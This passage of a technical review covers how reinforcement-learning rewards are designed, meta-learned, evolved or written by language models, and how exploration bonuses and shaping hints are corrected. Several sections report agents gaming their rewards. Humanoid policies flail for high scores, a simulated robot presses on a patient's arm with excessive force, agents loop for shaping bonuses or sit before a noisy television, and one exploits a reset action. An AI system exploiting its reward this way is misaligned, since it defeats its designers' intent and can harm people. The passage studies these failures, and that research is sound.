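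A designer who can do that much preparation may do better to train a policy instead. RL², which trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes, outperformed the learned reward. But the reward was easier to transfer to different agents. It still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, or replaced the policy gradient learner with Q-learning. RL² did poorly with the reversed actions and could not be used in the other two cases. Although the best reward depends on the agent, one reward can evidently work well for several agents.

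### Treating the learner as a black box

In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) train an intrinsic reward function without differentiating through the policy update. They treat the reward function as a second agent whose actions are the rewards and whose environment includes the policy and its updates. They train this agent with PPO to increase the objective return over whole lifetimes. A reward cannot affect behaviour until the next policy update, so their estimator leaves out the objective rewards that arrive before then.

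Using a reward agent avoids computing second derivatives and works with any learner in the inner loop. But the reward agent has to discover by trial and error how its rewards change the policy, which probably makes its training signal noisier. Pappalardo and colleagues leave a direct comparison with the gradient method to future work.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a point, closes a door or presses a button. Each new policy had only eight episodes, 4,000 steps in total, to learn from. The outer loop scored lifetimes with a detailed, hand-designed reward for progress, but the reward network received only a signal of success or failure. On new positions of the same objects, policies trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than policies trained directly with the hand-designed one. Policies trained on the success signal alone made little or no progress.

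The advantage comes from earlier training on similar tasks, and it shrinks when the new tasks differ. In another experiment, Pappalardo and colleagues trained the reward on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, such as pulling a lever. The policies still became better than the random ones they started from, but they succeeded considerably less often than on the training tasks. The results come from only three training runs for each learned reward, because the runs require so much computing.

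### From learned rewards to learned learning rules

LIRPG works only with policy gradient agents. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains that a later method, ExploRS, replaces a similar update with one that needs only samples of the agent's behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists LIRPG among the main methods with an inner and an outer optimisation. Unlike a potential-based bonus, LIRPG's bonus is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

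*AMFT* (2025) uses the one-update look-ahead outside reward design, to set the balance between imitating example answers and reinforcement learning when training language models. It scores each update on a separate validation batch.

Other researchers have used the outer loop to learn the whole learning rule, not just the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an update rule, learned on toy problems, that could also train agents to play Atari games. The most ambitious version so far is DiscoRL, described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). A network uses an agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent's policy and predictions should change. Many agents learn with this network in different environments, and the outer loop adjusts the network to improve their performance. The resulting rule matched or outperformed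 leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search. It also improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), that search took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Gaspard tried the procedure with much less computing power, training a rule on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The trained rule did better than the untrained rule on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on all six human-designed ones. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297. The other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average of 150. This is a single search by one independent researcher, so it is weak evidence of what the procedure can achieve with more computing power.

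Even DiscoRL's results come from agents that learn alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that when two agents learn to cooperate, each update to one changes the experience the other learns from. A rule that performed well in single-agent games may therefore not suit agents that learn together.

It is also unclear which kind of outer loop works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods. Some methods now search without gradients in the outer loop. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models help evolve programs that each define a complete update rule.

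## Reward functions selected by task score: Quake III agents and code written by language models

PGRD and LIRPG follow a gradient, so they need a reward that varies smoothly with its parameters and a way to calculate how the reward affects the agent. An outer loop needs neither if it tries out whole reward functions and keeps the best, as the searches for the foraging birds did. Such a search can change anything about a reward, including the structure of its code, but it takes a lot of computation because an agent must train on each candidate before it can be evaluated.

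In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto tried every reward on a coarse grid of values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the grid with genetic programming, which evolves small programs by mutating and recombining the best ones. Niekum tested it in the world where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. With hunger and thirst as its only inputs, the evolved reward did better than the best one on the grid, because evolution could choose values between the grid points. Adding random numbers as inputs slowed the search only a little. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) used gradient ascent in the same world and came close to the best grid reward within minutes.

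### Evolved rewards in capture the flag

Quake III Arena is a first-person video game. In its capture-the-flag mode, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play this mode in teams of two. Each agent makes 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game. The objective reward is the game's result, and an agent trained on that alone learned nothing.

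The game also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the opponents' flag or getting tagged. Each agent had its own table of 13 weights, and its internal reward at each step was the weight of whatever event had just happened. This internal reward had no term for winning. The inner loop trained the agent to collect the internal reward, and the outer loop changed the weights to raise the probability that the agent's team would win.

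Thirty agents trained in parallel, playing with and against one another. From time to time, the program estimated the chance that one agent would beat another. If the weaker agent's chance was below a threshold, it copied the stronger agent's policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. Training took about 450,000 games.

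Jaderberg and colleagues chose the sign of each initial weight by hand, positive for events that help the team and negative for those that hurt it. Evolution then multiplied weights by 0.8 or 1.2, which never changes their sign, so it could only adjust the size of each reward or penalty.

The rules also score each reward together with its agent's policy. When an agent is copied, all 13 of its reward weights stay unchanged with probability 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent, so a reward can spread just because its agent already plays well. In the optimal reward problem, by contrast, every candidate reward starts with a new agent.

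The weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opponents captured a flag both doubled. The agents also defended their base more often towards the end. The final weights may therefore suit a skilled player but not a beginner, though Jaderberg and colleagues don't report training a new agent on them.

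### How much the evolved weights added

The finished agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen. Their network has two parts that work at different speeds, which helps with memory and longer plans, so the evolved rewards explain only part of their success. The clearest published comparison comes from a simpler game in which two copies of an agent collect flags without opponents, with figures averaged over 10,000 matches.

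| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bots supplied with the game | 14 |
| Trained against itself, default points as reward | 9 |
| Trained in a population, default points as reward | 14 |
| Trained in a population, evolved reward | 23 |
| The same, with the two-speed network | 37 |

The third and fourth agents differ only in their reward, so the evolved reward weights added nine flags. That is about a third of the total rise from 9 to 37 flags, and the two-speed network added half of the rise.

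Some of the gain of nine may come from covering more events rather than from evolution's tuning of the weights. The game's default points reward only six of the 13 events and give no penalty when opponents capture the flag or tag the agent, whereas the evolved reward started with a weight on every event. An agent with fixed, hand-chosen weights on all 13 events would settle whether coverage matters, but the comparison does not include one. The test also has no opponents, so it cannot show whether the larger weights on tagging and defence were useful.

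The outer loop measured wins against other agents in the population, and people play differently from those agents. Two professional game testers practised on a single map for six hours, worked out the agents' preferred routes and won consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games.

### Reward code written by a language model

In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the reward function as a computer program. It receives a description of the task, such as turning a cup by 180 degrees, and the source code of the simulated environment with any existing reward removed. The search then goes through these steps:

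1. The model writes 16 reward programs.
2. A new policy trains on each program that runs.
3. The task score, for example the rate of success, picks the best of the 16.
4. The model receives that program with a summary of how each part of its reward and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of up to 400 candidates per task. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) identifies this as the approach's main computational burden, because each request to the language model leads to thousands of policy updates.

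The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the tests covered 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Ma and colleagues report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In their breakdown, however, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are 83 per cent of the 29, so the reported figure may include ties.

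The benchmark's designers had tuned the learner's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka benefited from more attempts, since it could try hundreds of programs and compare them by the same score that decided the final result.

Removing the summary of the reward's parts and leaving only the task score lowered the average normalised score by 28.6 per cent on the first group of tasks. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than one round of 32, so the improvement did not come only from having more candidates.

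Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better policies, which can happen when the learner is limited.

### What the successors found

Researchers have since changed nearly every step of this loop. *RF-Agent*, for example, arranges the candidates in a tree and uses UCT, the planner from the Atari experiments, to choose which one to revise. Other researchers still use the original design as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a small version with GPT-6 Astra for two rounds of two candidates each.

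*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods, including Eureka, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, and all methods used the same learner on a given task. All but one had nearly the same amount of policy training. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of candidates, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. One was judging each reward by the version of the policy that earned the most internal return during training, instead of by the last version.

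Reward functions written by the same model from the same prompt can differ greatly. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button, all eight reward programs were valid code, but the policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Each program was used to train only one policy, so the spread reflects luck in training as well as the quality of the code.

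Revising the reward functions over several rounds mattered less than Ma and colleagues' results suggest. When the model wrote 16 candidates in total, revising them over several rounds instead of writing them all at once made no clear difference on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst result.

The revisions also did not bring the rewards closer to the hand-written ones supplied with the tasks, as measured by a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on the same ten tasks, this distance fell significantly in one of 40 method-task combinations and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the hand-written ones did not produce better policies either.

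Some high-scoring rewards produced unwanted behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the policies and rated how natural they looked. In tasks with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available score for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

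The task scores are part of the problem, since a robot hand-scripted to hop along backwards also scores well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes more generally that Eureka can refine a reward but needs a person to define good performance.

### Why the best candidate looks too good

Even when the task score is sound, the candidate that scores highest in a large search has usually been partly lucky.

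Suppose 16 reward functions each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and luck in training gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring function would have a measured rate of about 68 per cent. In new training runs, it would average 50 per cent.

Now suppose the rewards do differ, with true rates that also have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the search runs each candidate k times, the share of the winner's lead that survives on fresh runs is on average

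10² / (10² + 10²/k).

That is a half for one run and ten elevenths for ten runs.

| Search | Winner's rate in the search | Winner's rate on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 equally good rewards, one run each | 68 | 50 |
| 16 different rewards, one run each | 75 | 62 |
| 16 different rewards, ten runs each | 69 | 67 |
| 160 different rewards, one run each | 88 | 69 |

The third search finds a better reward than the second, although its winning score is lower, so choosing between them by winning score would give the worse reward. The third and fourth searches both take 160 training runs. The fourth finds a slightly better reward, but its winning score is 19 points above that reward's true success rate. A wide search with few runs per candidate can therefore be a good way to find a reward, but its winning score is not a reliable measure of how good that reward is.

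For their final evaluation, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward and reported the average score. The same problem arose in choosing the search procedure for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, whose researchers tried 24 versions on four tasks and stopped when one was well ahead. They then checked that this version still ranked above their starting method when they excluded those four tasks.

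Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured the effect directly in small grid worlds with keys and doors. Each candidate was a reward bonus with 12 adjustable numbers, scored by the agent's average success rate over training. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other, which used a method called CMA-ES, also tried 120 but concentrated on values near those that had done well. Both searches ran each candidate three times on each of two tasks. Metoyer then ran the top three from each search ten more times per task, chose one from each search, and ran those two another 20 times.

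| Reward | Search | Re-evaluation | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| Chosen from random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |
| Task reward only | – | – | 0.145 |

The final figures here are averages of the published results for the two tasks. The CMA-ES reward's score fell by about 0.1 on re-evaluation and then did not change further. Its advantage over the task reward alone shrank from about 0.55 to 0.45, so most of the gain was real. The scores of the other two CMA-ES finalists fell by 0.12 and 0.18.

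However, all three finalists from random search scored higher in the re-evaluation, which selection on lucky scores cannot explain. Metoyer suggests that the re-evaluation may have used easier random seeds. If so, the search had inflated the CMA-ES scores by even more than their fall indicates.

The score of the reward from random search then dropped from 0.632 to 0.581 in the final runs. The re-evaluation scores can also be too high because they were used to pick one winner out of three, so a separate third set of runs is useful.

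### Rewards that a person can read

A person can read the 13 weights in Quake III, Metoyer's 12 numbers and the programs from Eureka. The network that Guo and colleagues trained for the Atari planner is far too large to read. They could check its bonus for a particular screen, but they could not tell from reading the network what bonus it would give on other screens.

Metoyer used a readable reward to predict a failure before it happened. The bonus gives the agent four needs, for new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent earns reward when the weighted sum of the squared needs goes down. Metoyer then added an action that sets all the needs to zero. With the weights that CMA-ES had found, using it on the first step pays

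0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64.

This is also the maximum bonus for a whole episode, so the agent can get all of it without touching a key or a door. Metoyer publicly registered a prediction that learning would collapse, and it did. In one of the two worlds, the agent's average success rate during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained there on the task reward alone, without the extra action, had reached 0.286. The search had never included that action, so it did not select against rewards that an agent could exploit with it.

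Reading can also expose mistakes. Ma and colleagues print a reward that GPT-4 wrote for a robot hand that turns an object to a target position. It includes a penalty for turning the object too fast, which applies above a speed of 0.5 and equals

exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

At a speed of 0.6 the penalty is 0.61, and at 1.5 it is 0.007. The formula penalises slightly excessive speed far more than very high speed, which is probably the opposite of what the name "angular velocity penalty" was meant to convey. A search by task score would still keep the program if the policy trained on it did well.

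But a reward that looks sensible can still fail. Dabney and Barto rewarded an agent with the optimal value of each state it visited, which should draw it towards the goal. The agent spent most of its time at another square, apparently because it could collect more reward by moving in a loop. It did no better than an agent with random negative rewards.

Metoyer's reward also did well in a third world that the search had not used, with an average success rate of 0.457 during training, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone. A hand-designed bonus specifically for the key and the locked door reached 0.768. One possible reason for the gap is that Metoyer's reward gives a bonus for only one door per episode. This world has several doors, so the agent may collect the bonus at an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. Metoyer could not check this because the saved records do not show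 which doors the agents opened.

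## Fixed bonuses that mislead, and two methods of correcting them

PGRD, LIRPG and Eureka all change a reward and then use the objective return to judge the change. A designer can instead take a bonus that worked elsewhere, multiply it by a constant and add it to the objective reward without this check. Researchers often add exploration bonuses this way. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, in the hope that it will come across rewards it would never find by moving at random.

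These bonuses multiply the score in some games and ruin it in others. One way to keep the gains without the losses is to limit how much objective return the agent may give up for the bonus. Another is to learn in which states the bonus is reliable.

### Paying for novelty and surprise

The simplest exploration bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If N is the number of visits, the bonus is 1/√N, so it falls to a tenth after 100 visits. Plain counting is little use in a video game, where exactly the same screen seldom appears twice. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the usual substitute, a pseudo-count. A density model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens seen so far. If the model gives a screen the probability ρ, and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more,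 the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a state that made up 5 of the first 500 observations, ρ is 5/500 and ρ′ is 6/501, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 5. A new screen that closely resembles common ones already has a high probability, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus is low.

Other bonuses depend on prediction errors. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts what will follow from the agent's action and gives the squared error as the bonus. It describes each screen by features from which a second network can infer the agent's action, so that things the agent cannot influence have little effect on the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) instead trains one network to reproduce the output of another, which has fixed random weights, on the screens the agent visits. The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

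### Why the pull of a bonus can last

Suppose one policy earns an objective return of 10 and no bonus, while another earns 9 and a bonus of 5. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the agent prefers the second policy, with a total of 14 against 10, and gives up a tenth of the objective return. At any weight below 0.2, it prefers the first. The designer rarely knows this threshold before training, and it differs from task to task.

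A bonus that fades should eventually stop causing this, but its effects can outlast it. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that past bonuses stay in the agent's value estimates, so agents explore too much and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Suppose each update moves a Q-value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, and bonuses have pushed the Q-value of one action up to 1. If the bonus now drops to zero and the action leads to nothing else of value, its Q-value is still 0.35 after ten more tries. The agent has to try the useless action 22 times in all to bring its Q-value below 0.1.

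Morere and Ramos therefore keep two sets of values. Q is based only on objective rewards and U only on bonuses, and the agent chooses actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero ends the exploration at once, because Q includes no bonuses. With the usual method, changing the bonus weight affects only later rewards.

A bonus for prediction errors may never fade. The standard illustration is a maze with a television that shows random noise. Suppose one pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. If nothing else in the maze gives as much reward per step, the agent maximizes its reward by staying in front of the television.

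*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) explains that a prediction error mixes what the agent has yet to learn with randomness that experience cannot remove. The paper analyses a bonus for information gain, which rewards the agent according to how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about how its world works. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the expected gain from the first flip is 0.19 (in natural logarithms). After 100 flips with about equal numbers of heads and tails, the expected gain from one more is about 0.005, although the outcome is still as unpredictable as it was at the start.

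Caron and colleagues prove that this bonus shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs do not exclude the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold. The values that the agent computes with the bonus then approach those it would compute without it. The proof concerns the limit, and the limit may be far off. Under further assumptions, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

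n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of states and actions together, and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. If d/α is 2, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. If d/α is 10, it takes 4,096 times as much. An agent that chooses its observations well may do better than this, because the rate applies to passive sampling.

Computing exact information gain takes a lot of computation, so Caron and colleagues train several models of the environment and reward the agent for going where the models' predictions disagree. When the agent watches the television, all the models learn to predict the same even odds, so the bonus disappears. Caron and colleagues report that planning with such a bonus substantially outperformed other methods in several environments where rewards are rare.

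### One setting for sixty games

Many of the successes of exploration bonuses come from a single Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which points are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever scores. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether the successes carry over to other games. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with each bonus separately on all 60 available games. Training usually lasted 200 million frames, with five runs per game in the comparisons they plot. The bonuses were ICM, RND and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. The baseline, ε-greedy, explores only by acting at random on a share of steps that falls to 1 per cent early in training.

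Ali Taïga and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing each bonus's weight by the final score on Montezuma's Revenge, then using that weight in every game. This outer loop evaluated the bonus in only one of the 60 games, so it gives no assurance that the bonus helps in the other 59.

On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and the newer RND both reached about 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. In six other games with rare rewards and a reputation for being hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. The table shows scores after 50 million frames in some games with large differences.

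| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS counts | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 66,996 | 0 | 58,349 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 60.5 |

At this point in training, the agent with CTS counts was ahead of ε-greedy in 19 games and behind in 41. The agent with RND was ahead in 33, behind in 26 and level in one, which is about what chance would produce if the bonus made no difference. Many of the gaps are small. CTS counts did worst even though their bonus fades, so a bonus that eventually fades can evidently still do harm within a normal training run.

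The bonus weights had been tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game, so they might have been too large for easy ones. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned the weights for CTS counts and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. The best weight for CTS counts fell to a fifth of its former value, and the agent's advantage over ε-greedy in Seaquest grew from 120 to 140 per cent. Easy games outside these five did not improve. The best weight for RND did not change, so tuning on Montezuma's Revenge cannot have made RND's weight unsuitable.

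Longer training did not help much either. When Ali Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, only RND continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge, and scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell. They suggest that a bonus may collapse once the agent stops making progress.

Noisy Networks, which is not a bonus, helped most consistently over all 60 games. It adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network, and training adjusts how much. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, attributes this consistency to the agent still learning from the true reward. The paper also notes that its version of RND leaves out other techniques that were critical to the original's final performance, so the comparison is between bonuses rather than complete systems.

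They attribute the small gains on hard games to the way Rainbow replays past experience. It replays surprising moments more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to send it back to the same place. This does not explain the harm in easy games, but a result from an early experiment may explain it. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, added a bonus for prediction errors to DQN in 14 Atari games. Learning was faster overall, but the score in Q\*bert fell. When the game changed abruptly, the predictor did not adapt fast enough, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus and the bonus no longer distinguished new states from old ones.

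### Requiring as much objective return as before

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, leave the bonus as it is and restrict what the agent may do for it. Let J^O(π) be the objective return of a policy π, and let J^I(π) be its return when the bonus is included. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), aims to

maximise J^I(π) subject to J^O(π) = max over π′ of J^O(π′).

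The policy trained on the mixed reward must earn as much objective return as the best policy trained on the objective reward alone. Taken literally, this condition is met only by policies that are optimal for the task, so the bonus could only affect which of them is chosen.

Nobody knows the maximum on the right, however, so EIPO replaces it with the return of a second policy, which learns from the objective reward alone while the mixed policy learns from both. The mixed policy then only has to match what a limited learner has achieved so far. A standard technique turns the constraint into a price α for falling short:

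min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of { J^I(π) + α[J^O(π) − max over π′ of J^O(π′)] }.

For the mixed policy, this amounts to learning from (1 + α)·R^O + bonus. In the earlier example, the better policy earns 10(1 + α) and the other earns 9(1 + α) + 5, so the agent prefers the better one once α exceeds 4.

EIPO trains the mixed policy and the objective-only policy in alternating stages. In each stage, the agent plays with one policy and uses the episodes to improve the other. EIPO switches stages when the current one stops making progress. After each stage that trains the mixed policy, it estimates how much more objective return that policy earns than the objective-only one, and lowers α in proportion to the difference. If the mixed policy earns less, EIPO raises α.

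If the bonus leads the mixed policy to a new source of points, the objective-only policy also learns from those episodes, which raises the standard the mixed policy has to meet. Because each policy learns from episodes the other played, the two must stay similar. EIPO limits how far they move apart by using the clipping from PPO, the learning algorithm in these experiments.

Chen and colleagues built a small maze to show the problem. A spot at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. A corridor at the bottom contains dots that move to new random places in every episode, so RND keeps giving a bonus for them. The dots distracted the agent with a fixed weight on the bonus, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about half a million steps while the agent explored, levelled off when the agent found the spot, and rose after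 a million steps.

They then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs for each method and game. They report the estimated probability that one method outscores another, where 0.5 means neither has a consistent advantage.

| Comparison | Probability of a higher score |
|---|---|
| RND over objective reward only | 0.49 |
| EIPO over objective reward only | 0.65 |
| EIPO over RND with a fading weight | 0.59 |

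The first row agrees with the results of Ali Taïga and colleagues, although PPO does not replay old experience. Rainbow's replay therefore cannot fully explain why bonuses fail to help on average. It may still explain the results in some of the hard games, such as Venture, where RND helped PPO but made no visible difference to Rainbow.

EIPO's advantage of 0.65 is clear, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.62 to 0.67, but it failed to outscore the plain learner in about a third of comparisons. The comparison with a fading weight shows how much EIPO's adjustment during training adds. The fading-weight baseline, which reduces the weight on the bonus along the same straight line in every game, did better than a constant weight. EIPO's adjustment differed from game to game. In most games α rose over time, but in Carnival it fell late in training, and the score jumped at the same time.

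Chen and colleagues also tried several fixed weights in each of a few games, but none helped consistently. Making the bonus about as large as the objective reward substantially improved RND in James Bond and worsened it in Yars' Revenge. James Bond is considered easy to explore, so a designer would have had reason to choose a small weight for it. EIPO outperformed RND even when RND's weight was tuned for each game.

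To check that these gains did not come with worse results on hard games, they looked separately at the games where RND beats the plain learner. EIPO's mean score relative to PPO was 436 (interval 109 to 875), against 385 for RND (86 to 757). The intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence supports the claim that EIPO does no worse than RND on these games, but not that it does better.

### Learning how far to trust a hint

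A designer who knows something about the task can write a more specific bonus, such as a reward for moving towards the goal. Such a hint may be good in some states and bad in others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give it a learned weight z that can differ for every state and action:

R^I(s, a) = R^O(s, a) + z(s, a) · hint(s, a).

The outer loop changes z to raise the objective return. It only learns how to use an existing bonus, whereas LIRPG must learn the whole bonus.

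One test is cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The objective reward is −1 when the pole falls, and the hint adds 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leans. If the designer had confused left and right, the agent would learn from the hint to knock the pole over. But the weight z can be negative, and a negative value would turn the faulty hint into a penalty for the wrong push.

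Hu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating how the weights z affect the policy. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that it can respond to them. The second passes the gradient through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. The third also tracks how all earlier weights shaped the current policy, which is more accurate but takes more computation. They report that their methods made full use of good bonuses, ignored bad ones and in some tests turned harmful bonuses into useful ones.

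Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the search change more of the reward and evaluate it after the policy has settled. Their method, BARFI, learns all three φ functions in

R^I(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · R^O(s, a) + φ₃(s) · hint(s, a).

If the hint misleads the agent, φ₃ can become zero or negative, and φ₁ can add a bonus the designer never thought of.

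The gradient comes from a condition that holds once learning has stopped. Let u(θ, φ) be the average policy update. At the settled policy u is zero, and it must stay zero when φ changes slightly, so

dθ/dφ = −(∂u/∂φ) / (∂u/∂θ).

In the two-action task with rewards of 1 and 0, b is the extra bonus on the good action. Adding a pull of 0.1θ towards zero makes learning settle and gives u = p(1 − p)(1 + b) − 0.1θ. With b = 0, θ settles at about 1.50, and the formula gives dθ/db ≈ 0.77. It therefore predicts that raising b to 0.1 will raise θ by 0.077, and solving the equation again gives an actual increase of 0.073. The calculation uses only the end point, so the program does not have to store the thousands of earlier updates. In place of the division, a neural network requires inverting a very large matrix. BARFI approximates this inversion with a series, and its time and memory grow only in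 proportion to the number of parameters.

Evaluating the settled policy avoids LIRPG's short look-ahead, but a learner that always settles at the optimum doesn't need a bonus. In BARFI, Gupta and colleagues address this by having the search also learn the agent's discount factor γ and subtract a penalty proportional to γ from the objective return. The penalty deliberately pushes the agent toward short-sightedness, so the search favors rewards with which even a short-sighted agent does well. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.001 now, so it would barely affect the agent's choices. A reward that marks the right action at every step works even for an agent that doesn't look ahead.

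A policy that has stopped changing may also fall short of the optimum because the learning rule is biased. Gupta and colleagues prove that some combination of reward and discount factor exactly cancels two common biases in policy gradient methods. Like Sorg's proof for planners with a wrong model, theirs does not guarantee that a search will find that combination.

### How much return the search recovers

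Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad hints in cart-pole and in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In cart-pole, the good hint rewarded the agent for agreeing with an effective policy, and the bad hint rewarded it for agreeing with a poor one. In Mountain Car, the imperfect hint rewarded high speed.

| Method | Cart-pole, good hint | Cart-pole, bad hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
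|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In cart-pole, the bad hint reduced the return from about 500 to 9 when the agent simply added it to the reward. BARFI recovered 95 per cent of that loss. In Mountain Car it recovered about three quarters, measured against the 0.99 achieved with the good hint. With a good hint, BARFI reduced the return only slightly, by about 12 points in cart-pole.

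The surprising result in the last row occurs because the hints depend on the action as well as the state. The safety guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. The bonuses along a path still cancel, leaving only the negative of the potential of the first state and action. The agent therefore loses the full value of the hint whenever it takes the recommended action, which penalizes it for following good advice and rewards it for ignoring bad advice.

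These figures compare BARFI with other ways of using a hint, but not with an agent that learns from the objective reward alone. They show that BARFI limits the damage from a bad hint, but not whether the designer would have been better off with no hint.

In a grid world, the agent got a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a misguided bonus of 50 each time it entered the middle square. Entering that square twice gives as much reward as reaching the goal, so an agent that adds the two rewards can score well by repeatedly stepping in and out of it. BARFI learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty.

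The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The objective reward was forward movement, and the hint was a penalty for using the motors. With the usual penalty, all methods learned to run. With four times that penalty, only BARFI and a variant that stores the whole learning path made progress. The outer loop scored only forward movement, so ignoring the motor penalty did not lower an agent's score. A designer who cared about energy or wear would have to include them in the objective reward.

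### Restricting the policy or rewriting the reward

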